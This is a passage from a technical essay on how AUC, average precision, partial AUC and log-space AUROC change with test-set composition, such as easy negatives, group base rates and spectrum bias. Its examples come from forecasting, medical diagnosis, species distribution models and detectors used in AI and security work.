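$$\overline{\text{AUC}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{m}\,\text{AUC}_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in group k and m is the total. In the first experiment this gives 0.5, apart from sampling error. Another option is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above the island's own median. That equalises the base rates, but it may no longer answer the researcher's question.

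A few extreme AUCs from small groups can distort the average. Forming the groups also requires knowing how often the event occurs in each one, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Hamill and Juras therefore add a check that works with any metric, which is to score a forecast with no skill beyond the local climate and see whether the result is zero.

They also measured the effect on real forecasts with a different metric, the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes-or-no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain across the continental United States, in January and February from 1979 to 2003, the score was about 0.415 when all the forecasts were pooled into one table. It was about 0.28 when averaged over six categories of local rain frequency.

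### The hospital as a predictor of pneumonia

Hospitals can differ in base rate as much as the two kinds of account do. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

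A network trained on both hospitals' images had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. In the full data set, about three quarters of positive-negative pairs combine images from different hospitals. A separate network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of these images, so information in the pixels could have been used to rank those pairs by hospital.

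### Predicting how hard a task is

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same weakness when they tested methods that estimate a task's difficulty before anyone attempts it. Their data cover 5,230 tasks for AI agents (language models together with the software they act through), drawn from 17 benchmarks in fields such as coding, web navigation and mathematics. Krsteski and Meyer used records of which agents succeeded at which tasks to fit an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task. In their model, the probability of success rises with θ − β.

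Earlier work judged difficulty predictors by AUC. Each attempt's score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, with successful attempts as positives and failed attempts as negatives. Krsteski and Meyer computed this AUC for several deliberately crude predictors. They also counted how often each predictor correctly ordered two tasks from the same benchmark.

| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Pairs within a benchmark in the right order |
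|---|---|---|
| Its own fitted difficulty (the oracle) | 0.937 | 100% |
| The mean difficulty of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

Giving every task its benchmark's mean difficulty thus yields an AUC of 0.806, against a ceiling of 0.937, without distinguishing any two tasks in the same benchmark. (The 0% looks worse than guessing only because tied pairs earn no credit here. With half credit for ties it would be 50%.)

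Only part of the 0.806 comes from the benchmark means. Giving every task the same difficulty already yields an AUC of 0.715, because the score includes the agent's ability and stronger agents succeed more often. Knowing the benchmark adds 0.091, and knowing each task's difficulty adds another 0.131. The AUC therefore mixes group effects from agents and benchmarks with the prediction quality it is supposed to measure.

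Krsteski and Meyer wanted to help benchmark designers choose among candidate tasks, which requires ranking tasks within a benchmark. They rescaled task difficulties so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread, and switched to rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Their best predictor reached 0.399 when its training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of its training data.

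### When the user must choose across groups

Recognising the group is useful when someone has to choose cases from several groups. If the company's reviewers have time for 1,000 of the 2,000 replies, the detector that uses only the account will send them 600 of the 620 harmful ones, compared with about 310 in a random selection.

In slides on their work, Hamill and Juras consider a similar objection, that pooled scores are correct if the reference is the combined climate of both islands. They reply that one can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because the varying climate is a lurking variable that ought to be among the predictors, and because doing so makes real differences in skill harder to see.

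That answer is too strict for the reviewers, who have to rank replies from both kinds of account. Pooled AUC measures how well a detector does this. But the company already knows which accounts have a record, so a detector is worth running only if it improves on that knowledge. Its pooled AUC should be compared with 0.839, the AUC from using the account record alone, rather than with 0.5, the AUC from guessing. By the same standard, the pneumonia network's 0.931 is an improvement on a baseline of 0.861.

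The benefit also depends on the base rates staying as they were in the test. Zech and colleagues' joint network had an AUC of 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. They also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two original hospitals. Compared with equal pneumonia rates, a roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals raised the AUC on new pooled images from them, but not on the Indiana X-rays.

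Pooled AUC measures how often the detector ranks a positive above a negative when both are drawn from anywhere in the evaluated population. Within-group AUC restricts the comparison to pairs from the same group. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, prefer within-group AUC for models that help doctors choose whom to treat, because doctors choose among the patients of one centre.

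One detector can have a higher AUC than another within every group but a lower AUC when the groups are pooled. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 239 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC in all four tasks. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the other method had the higher AUC on some mix of the tasks. Converting scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, which suggests that they came from differences in scale between tasks. Many reversals also depended on how the researchers judged whether an answer was correct.

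### How to average, and which groups drop out

The value of within-group AUC depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.60 among replies to accounts with a record and 0.90 among replies to ordinary accounts. Weighting the groups by cases, as Hamill and Juras do, gives 0.75. Weighting them by pairs, as in Bulut's formula, gives 0.62, because the first group contains 92% of the within-group pairs.

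van Klaveren and colleagues found a difference of this size in real data. Their model predicted death within six months of a brain injury for 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. They measured it with the concordance index, which extends AUC to outcomes that occur at different times. The average over centres was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates counted for more. The pooled figure, 0.80, lay between them.

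A group that contains only positives or only negatives has no positive-negative pairs to compare, so it has no AUC and can't be included in the average. Researchers often also leave out groups with very few cases of one class, because their AUCs are too noisy. Van Klaveren and colleagues used only centres with more than five deaths. Bulut could use only 22 of 128 maths problems, because the model almost always answered the others correctly. Within-group AUC therefore describes only the groups where the outcome varies, which may be a small and unusual part of deployment traffic.

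Pooled AUC includes these groups. If the company adds 1,000 harmless replies from a recipe service to its test, and the detector scores them all below 0.1, the pooled AUC rises from 0.839 to 0.907 while the within-group AUC stays at 0.5.

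## Do other ranking metrics avoid the problem?

Every common ranking metric depends on the choice of test cases, but different metrics respond to different changes. To compare them, we can raise the number of negatives in the seven-case example from four to twelve in two ways. We can add eight easy negatives scored 0.05, as before, or triple the existing negatives, so that there are three at each of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Tripling makes positives rarer but keeps the same mix of negatives.

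| Metric | Original seven cases | Eight easy negatives added | Negatives tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.75 |
| Partial AUC up to 25% FPR | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| TPR at 25% FPR | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average precision | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.578 |
| Base rate | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Partial AUC here is the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to 25%. Adding easy negatives raises all three metrics that come from the ROC curve but doesn't affect average precision. Tripling the negatives changes only average precision, which falls.

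In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. When they sampled more or fewer negatives at random, average precision changed a lot, while AUC and the partial AUC up to 10% FPR stayed the same. When they instead added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUC and partial AUC changed but average precision didn't.

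### Average precision

The precision at a positive depends only on the cases that score at least as high. The eight negatives at 0.05 score below every positive, so they don't affect it. Tripling the negatives triples the false alarms at every threshold, so the precision at the positive scored 0.6 falls from 2/3 to 2/5.

Adding negatives can therefore lower average precision but never raise it. If one of the eight new negatives scored 0.45 instead of 0.05, average precision would fall to 0.722, while AUC would still rise to 0.889.

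Other changes to the test set still affect average precision. If an easy negative at 0.05 replaces the hard one at 0.7, average precision and AUC both rise to 0.917. Adding three easy positives at 0.95 to the original seven cases raises average precision to 0.931 and AUC to 0.875, and the increase is larger for average precision. Differences between groups also affect average precision. The detector that uses only whether an account has a record of abuse has an average precision of 0.59, far above the base rate of 0.31, although it can't rank any two replies within a group.

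Because the floor for average precision is roughly the base rate, one might divide by the base rate to get the lift over guessing. In the example, lift rises from 1.8 to 3.8 when we add the easy negatives, even though average precision hasn't changed. It also rises when we triple the negatives, to 2.9, even though average precision has fallen. (With the exact floors for tests this small, 0.58 for seven cases and 0.33 for fifteen, lift still rises, from 1.3 to 2.3 and 1.7.)

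Subtracting the base rate doesn't work either. The difference rises from 0.33 to 0.56 with the easy negatives and to 0.38 with the tripled ones. Richardson and colleagues tried division, subtraction and rescaling between the base rate and 1. None made average precision comparable across base rates, because the base rate's effect depends on how well the classifier ranks cases.

### The dispute over class imbalance

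Many papers recommend AUPRC over AUC when positives are rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this advice to a remark by Davis and Goadrich in 2006 that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. Davis and Goadrich reasoned that many extra false alarms may barely change the FPR.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots of data with few positives mislead because people misinterpret specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Its point on the ROC plot is close to the left edge and looks excellent, but the detector flags 80 positives and 99 negatives, so more than half of its alarms are false.

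Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate π can calculate precision from it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

In one simulation, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when there were 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 when there were 99.

McDermott and colleagues compare the areas under the two curves. Their formula for AUC averages the FPR over thresholds t set at each positive's score, and they prove a matching one for AUPRC:

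$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

where F(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. Apart from the base rate, the only difference is the division by F(t). F(t) is small at high thresholds, so false alarms there lower AUPRC more.

They then consider the effect of correcting a single mistake, meaning a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Swapping the two always raises AUC by the same amount. Their second theorem is that the gain in AUPRC is larger for mistakes at higher scores. The seven cases contain two such mistakes. Swapping the negative at 0.7 with the positive at 0.6 raises average precision to 0.867, and swapping the pair at 0.5 and 0.4 raises it to 0.806. Either swap raises AUC to 0.833.

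The theorem has exceptions when average precision is computed from a finite ranking, because the gain from correcting a mistake also depends on how many positives rank above it. Suppose a ranking has four negatives at the top, then four positives, one negative and one positive. Swapping the fourth negative with the positive just below it raises that positive's precision from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Swapping the last negative with the positive just below it raises that positive's precision from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. Corrections near the top still tend to add more, which is why AUPRC suits people who act only on the highest scores.

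A third theorem considers two groups with different base rates and assumes that scores in the low-rate group are calibrated, so that a score of 0.2 there means a 20% chance of being positive. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certain to be within the high-rate group. McDermott and colleagues simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever of 15 random reshufflings of the ranking had the highest AUPRC. The AUC within the 1% group fell. When they chose by AUC instead, both groups improved. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the base rates were similar, but AUPRC favoured the high-rate group more as the difference in base rates grew.

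McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of those, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most commonly cited paper is by Davis and Goadrich, who compared ROC and precision-recall curves but didn't recommend the area under either one over the other. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody knows how people will use the model, when missed positives are a serious problem, or when several groups must benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

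Test sets often become more imbalanced because somebody has added easy negatives, which raise AUC even though imbalance alone doesn't. Richardson and colleagues give this explanation for ecological studies that report inflated AUCs over larger regions. Critics who say AUC is too high on imbalanced data can therefore be right about a particular data set, even though imbalance isn't the cause.

McDermott and colleagues consider such complaints irrelevant to comparing models, since what matters is whether the metric favours the right improvements. Their argument holds if easy negatives shrink every gap by the same factor, but not for detectors A and B from the recipe example, whose order depended on the share of easy negatives.

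### Detectors with the same AUC

Two detectors can also have the same AUC but perform very differently at low FPRs. Richardson and colleagues simulated two such detectors, following a design by Saito and Rehmsmeier. For detector C, the positives' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the negatives' scores cluster near 0. For detector D, the negatives' scores are spread evenly and the positives' scores cluster near 1. The distributions imply an AUC of 0.80 for both. But at an FPR of 1%, C finds 32% of the positives and D finds 4%, because some of D's negatives score as high as its highest-scoring positives.

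Researchers who study privacy attacks have adopted metrics that show this difference. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a trained model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that averages over all records don't show whether an attack can confidently identify anyone. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and ranks everyone else at random has an AUC of only 0.505, but it is a serious breach for that 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, it finds 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would.

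Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, and their own was ten times more powerful at low FPRs. Some researchers in AI alignment also recommend this practice, since the events that detectors look for there may be rare and a single one may matter a great deal. They suggest plotting ROC curves with logarithmic axes as well, because detectors with AUCs around 0.99 can be hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot.

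The difference between AUC and average precision matters when somebody can act on only a small part of a ranking. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested methods for finding training labels that an attacker has changed, so that a defender can delete the images whose labels look most suspicious. Their data set has 50,000 images, 1,500 of them with a changed label. In an attack meant to make a model mistake cars for trucks, an existing method called Confident Learning had an AUC of 0.961 and an average precision of 0.480. Their own method, which compares each image with the average features of each class, had almost the same AUC, 0.959, but an average precision of 0.789.

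An AUC of 0.96 means that, on average, about 1,900 of the 48,500 correct labels rank above a changed label. One method can produce that average by ranking most changed labels at the very top and a few far down, and another by ranking nearly all of them some way below the top. A defender who deletes 3,000 images would get very different results from the two methods. Dey and Islam attribute the near-equal AUCs to the large, easy part of the ranking that the deletions never reach. Confident Learning had the higher AUC in two of the four attacks, but its average precision was lower in all four, by 0.29 to 0.39.

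### Partial AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR

Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of 0 to a limit α. Dividing this area by α gives the average TPR over that range. Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUC to researchers who care mainly about the top of the ranking, for example because they can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. In their antibody data, the better model beat a simple baseline by 0.02 in AUC (0.89 vs. 0.87), but by 0.07 in partial AUC up to 10% FPR.

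Partial AUC still depends on the share of easy negatives. If 90% of negatives are easy and score below every positive, the entire ROC curve for the hard negatives fits between 0% and 10% FPR. The average TPR over that range then equals the AUC on the hard negatives, which is 0.70 for the detector whose pooled AUC was 0.97.

This match is exact only when the limit equals the share of hard negatives. If half of the negatives are easy, a 10% limit covers only the first fifth of the hard-negative curve. If 99% are easy, the hard-negative curve ends at 1% FPR, the TPR is 1 from there to the 10% limit, and the partial AUC is 0.97. The part of the hard-negative curve that a fixed limit covers therefore depends on the share of easy negatives in the test set.

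Software can report the same partial area on different scales. The scikit-learn function that Richardson and colleagues used applies the McClish correction, which rescales the area so that random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The correction turns an average TPR of 0.70 up to 10% FPR into 0.84.

TPR at a fixed FPR also depends on the share of negatives that are easy, because easy negatives squeeze the ROC curve to the left. If 90% of negatives are easy and the detector flags none of them, an overall FPR of 1% means it flags 10% of the hard negatives. If 99% are easy, it can flag all the hard negatives and still have an FPR of 1%. Detector C's TPR at 1% FPR rises from 0.32 to 0.56 if we add nine easy negatives for every original one. "TPR at 1% FPR" may therefore be a much stricter requirement in one paper than in another.

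A very low FPR also needs many negatives. In a test with fewer than 1,000 of them, a single false alarm already exceeds 0.1%.

### Log-space and weighted AUROC

Some newer metrics use a range of FPRs but give more weight to low ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared detectors of prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. Instead they used log-space AUROC, the area under the curve when the FPR axis is logarithmic and runs from 0.1% to 10%. Divided by the width of the range, so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

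$$\frac{1}{\ln(b/a)}\int_a^b \text{TPR}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}, \qquad a = 0.001,\; b = 0.1$$

When AUC is computed with FPR on a logarithmic scale, FPRs from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUC, FPRs from 0.1% to 1% make up less than 1% of the plot's width. Using the logarithmic version therefore assumes that halving the FPR is equally valuable anywhere in the range it covers, whether from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that nothing outside that range matters.

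On a logarithmic axis, adding easy negatives shifts the curve left without changing its shape. With 90% easy negatives, the shift is a factor of ten, so the range from 0.1% to 10% covers hard-negative FPRs from 1% to 100%. Adding hard negatives shifts the curve right. Cunningham and colleagues included harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection with many prompts that look harmful, and expected higher FPRs on these than on typical user requests. If FPRs were ten times lower on real traffic, their range of 0.1% to 10% would correspond to 0.01% to 1% there.

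Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, proposed an exponentially weighted AUROC for detectors of machine-written text, where a false alarm may mean accusing an honest student of cheating. It is the average TPR when each FPR f has the weight

$$p(f) = \frac{k\,e^{-kf}}{1-e^{-k}}, \qquad k = 20\ln 2$$

The weight halves with every 5 percentage points of FPR. Half of the total weight falls on FPRs below 5%, but only 13% falls on FPRs below 1%. Ayoobi and colleagues chose 5% because other papers on machine-written text often report the TPR at an FPR below that. The metric therefore suits uses where an FPR of a few per cent is tolerable. That is much looser than the 0.1% recommended for privacy attacks, and may be too loose for a university that checks thousands of honest essays.

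The table compares the metrics on detectors C and D, before and after adding nine easy negatives for every original negative. The easy negatives score below every positive.

| Metric | C, original negatives | D, original negatives | C, 90% easy | D, 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Partial AUC up to 10% FPR | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
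| Log-space AUROC | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Exponentially weighted AUROC | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

All the metrics except AUC separate C from D on the original negatives. Adding easy negatives raises every value and narrows the gaps between the two detectors. Partial AUC no longer separates them, because its range now covers the whole hard-negative curve, and the area under that curve is 0.80 for both.

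Ayoobi and colleagues also try to measure how much a detector's behaviour changes between populations, such as news articles and product reviews. For each population, they find the threshold that maximises TPR minus FPR and record the FPR there. They then multiply the average weighted AUROC by a stability score, $e^{-\lambda\sigma}$, where σ is the standard deviation of these FPRs and λ = 10 ln 2, so a σ of 0.1 halves the result.

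The stability score is meant for detectors in use, which need one threshold fixed in advance, but its calculation chooses a new threshold for each population. If a detector scored every review 0.3 higher than an equivalent news article, the best threshold for reviews would also be 0.3 higher, and the FPR at that threshold would be the same as for articles. The stability score would be perfect, even though a single fixed threshold would flag far more honest reviews than articles.

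### From false-positive rates to alarms

An FPR is easier to judge when converted to a number of false alarms. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) does this for detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, which score each frame by how much it differs from the normal frames in a training set. The average AUC was 0.704 when the training and test frames came from the same data set, but 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different data sets.

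Rashidi set each threshold to catch 90% of the unusual frames and assumed ten frames per second, or 36,000 per hour. The median was 26,406 false alarms per hour within the same data set and 31,931 over all tests. A detector that guesses at random would have to flag 90% of all frames to catch 90% of the unusual ones, producing 32,400 false alarms in an hour of normal video. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce 360 per hour.

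These figures count frames, and a practical system would probably merge consecutive flagged frames into one alarm, so a guard would see fewer alarms than the figures suggest. Catching 90% of unusual frames is also a demanding requirement for detectors this weak. A higher threshold would reduce the alarms but miss more events.

The conversion also assumes that the test has the same mix of negatives as the traffic. Suppose the chat company measures an FPR of 1% on a test set in which nine in ten negatives are recipe replies, none of which the detector flags. The FPR on the remaining tenth is then 10%. If the company installs the detector on the chemistry-homework service, which produces 100,000 harmless replies a day, all as hard as that remaining tenth, it would expect 1,000 false alarms a day but get 10,000.

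## How large is the effect where it has been measured?

Many of the measurements come from medicine, where researchers call the problem the spectrum effect or spectrum bias. A test's measured accuracy depends on which people with and without the disease are in the study. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice.

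### The same test on different patients

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe how it briefly seemed to be a useful test for bowel cancer. In an early study, CEA levels were raised in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and were much lower in normal people and people with various other conditions. Later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers, and patients with other cancers or other gut disorders, and the test was much less accurate. Doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis and screening, and now measure it only to follow patients who already have a diagnosis.

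The later studies changed both classes at once. They included early cancers, which are harder to detect than advanced ones, and people with other gut disorders, who are harder to distinguish from cancer patients than healthy people are. The results therefore don't show how much of the fall came from each change.

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) comes closer to isolating one of the two. The study included 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors wanted to confirm or rule out a urinary tract infection. Before any tests, the doctors recorded how likely they thought an infection was. Every patient then had a dipstick test and a laboratory culture, and the culture determined whether there was an infection. The dipstick detected 92% of infections (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%) among the 107 patients whose doctors had put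 the probability above 50%, and 56% among the other 259.

Both groups had the same clinic, laboratory and dipstick, so the difference comes from the patients. The size of the difference is uncertain because the second group must have included few patients with an infection. The published interval is 3% to 79%, which is so lopsided that the 3 may be a misprint for 30. A lower TPR at a fixed threshold doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUC, since the FPR may fall too.

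Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose performance changed both in people with the disease and in people without it. The test's positive likelihood ratio, which is TPR divided by FPR, is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. It was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

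They also simulated the effect by giving each person a true value, such as fasting blood glucose, and counting the person as diseased if that value was 7 or more. The simulated test measures the value with some error, so most of the people it misclassifies have true values close to 7. When the true values form a single bell curve and 20% of people have the disease, the test has a TPR of 85% and a specificity (1 minus the FPR) of 95%. When the values form two separate humps, with 20% still diseased, the TPR is 98% and the specificity is 99%, because fewer people are near the cut-off. A study can produce two humps by recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

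Such a difference could change a doctor's decision. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In their example, one study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a TPR and specificity of 97% each. Another study, in the general population, finds 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's results, and a 50% chance according to the second's.

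### Healthy controls and suspected patients

Researchers can estimate how much study design matters in general by collecting many studies of the same test and comparing those with a certain design feature to those without it. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, note that few projects have done this for test accuracy. They cite two, by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006).

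Both projects used the relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR). The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The RDOR is the average DOR of studies with a design feature divided by the average DOR of studies without it. An RDOR above 1 means that studies with the feature report higher accuracy.

Lijmer's team analysed 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Rutjes's team analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses that Lijmer's team had not used. The table gives their main results, with 95% confidence intervals.

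| Design feature | RDOR, Lijmer (1999) | RDOR, Rutjes (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people compared with a separate control group | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | – |
| Severe cases compared with healthy controls | – | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Different reference tests for different patients | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | about 1.6, not significant |
| Data collected retrospectively | – | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | no effect on average | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |
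| No description of the population | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) | – |
| Patients selected because a doctor had referred them for the test | – | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) |

In both projects, the choice of cases and controls had the largest estimated effect, but the 3.0 is more precise than the 4.9. The 4.9 rests on only five studies from two meta-analyses, and its interval is wide enough to include no effect. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller in the one of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Rutjes's team argued that part of the 3.0's precision came from a model in which a design feature has the same effect on every test.

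Studies of patients whom a doctor had referred for the test found about half the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of studies that enrolled everyone with certain symptoms. Rutjes's team speculated that doctors treat the obvious cases without the test and never send the obviously healthy for it. The remaining patients would all be plausible candidates for the disease, and so the hardest to classify with the test.

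An RDOR of 3 can be converted to a change in AUC if we assume that a test has the same DOR, θ, at every threshold. The area under its ROC curve is then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\theta}{(\theta-1)^2}\,\bigl(\theta - 1 - \ln\theta\bigr)$$

The median DOR in the 31 meta-analyses was 30, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.913. Tripling the DOR to 90 raises the AUC to 0.960, and multiplying it by the lower and upper ends of Lijmer's interval instead gives 0.946 and 0.971. By the mixture formula, adding easy negatives until they make up 54% of all negatives would also raise the AUC from 0.913 to 0.960. For a weaker test, with a DOR of 10, tripling the DOR raises the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91.

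That comparison is probably wrong to attribute the whole effect to easy negatives. Severe cases also raise the TPR, and an odds ratio combines that increase with the lower FPR from healthy controls. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. Across all the sources of bias it covered, the effects were generally stronger on TPR than on specificity (1 − FPR), so the choice of positives may matter at least as much as the choice of negatives.

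*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the RDOR may stay close to 1 when a bias moves TPR and specificity in opposite directions. For example, a test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% has a DOR of 36, and so does a test with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, even though the second test raises twice as many false alarms.

### Why some medical comparisons find no effect

Some meta-analyses split their studies by type of control, and the results vary. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* covers a blood marker for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hard negatives are patients with the same inflammation but no infection. The pooled AUC was 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) in four trials that used only such patients as controls, and 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) in six trials that also included healthy people. The meta-analysis describes the two values as similar and did not test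 the difference. But the share of misordered pairs falls from 15% to 10%. Making a third of the controls healthy would be enough to produce that drop if healthy people always scored below patients with sepsis.

The difference is reversed for AI systems that look for osteonecrosis of the hip (bone death from poor blood supply) in medical images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reports a DOR of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. Adding healthy controls is very unlikely to lower the DOR of the same system that much. But the two groups of studies tested different systems on different images, and the four studies may simply have had better systems.

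*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after removing four studies whose controls were people not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five studies had a pooled specificity of 0.99. Xpert detects genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium, which other spinal diseases don't produce, so it almost never raises a false alarm on hard negatives, and adding easy ones can't improve its specificity much.

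A weaker version of the effect appears when researchers compare base rates instead of types of control. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which one in three showed a statistically significant association between the base rate and either TPR or specificity. In pooled analyses, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that the base rate rose. Specificity would then be 2 to 10 points lower in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease than in one where 10% do. This drop comes from harder negatives rather than directly from the base rate. Clinics with more disease also tend to see fewer obviously healthy people, because those people have already been screened out.

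### Enlarging the map

Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where a species lives from conditions such as temperature and rainfall. Each place on the map is a case, positive if the species occurs there (a presence) and negative if it does not (an absence). The researcher decides where the map ends, which determines how many absences lie in deserts, seas or mountains where nobody would expect the species.

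Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008) considered this the most important of five objections to AUC. In their example, a species is present at 10 places and absent from 90, and a model predicts it at 20 places, including all 10 where it occurs. The predicted range is twice the true range, yet the model's TPR is 1 and its specificity is 80/90, or 0.89. The middle row of the table shows this example. The other rows change only the number of absences, assuming that the model never predicts the species at the places a larger map adds.

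| Absences on the map | False presences | Specificity | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.50 |

The AUC values are calculated from yes-or-no predictions, so each is the average of TPR and specificity. The species is present at half of the 20 predicted places, whichever map the researcher used.

Several studies have found that models predict rare species better than widespread ones. Lobo and colleagues argue that this is probably an artefact of the same kind. On a map of fixed size, a species with a small range has more absences, and more of them are in places unlike its habitat. The same FPR also enlarges the predicted range of a rare species proportionally more. On a map with 1,000 places, an FPR of 5% adds about 50 false presences for a species that lives in 10 of them, which makes the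 predicted range about six times its true size. For a species that lives in 500 places, it adds only 25.

Lobo and colleagues conclude that AUC describes how restricted a species is within the study area and is a poor measure of the model's quality. In their example, a species occurs at 40% of places in one half of a territory and 60% in the other. A model that gives exactly these probabilities is as accurate as its information allows, but its AUC is only 0.6.

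Jiménez-Valverde, Acevedo and colleagues, in *Discrimination capacity in species distribution models*, later tested how far AUC can move while the predicted probabilities remain correct. They drew 10,000 probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, and then made each case a presence with exactly that probability. A model that outputs these probabilities is perfectly calibrated. Its AUC averaged 0.83. The exact value is 5/6, because the scores of presences then have density 2s and those of absences 2(1 − s), and

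$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 2s\,\bigl(2s - s^2\bigr)\,ds = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

where $2s - s^2$ is the share of absences that score below s.

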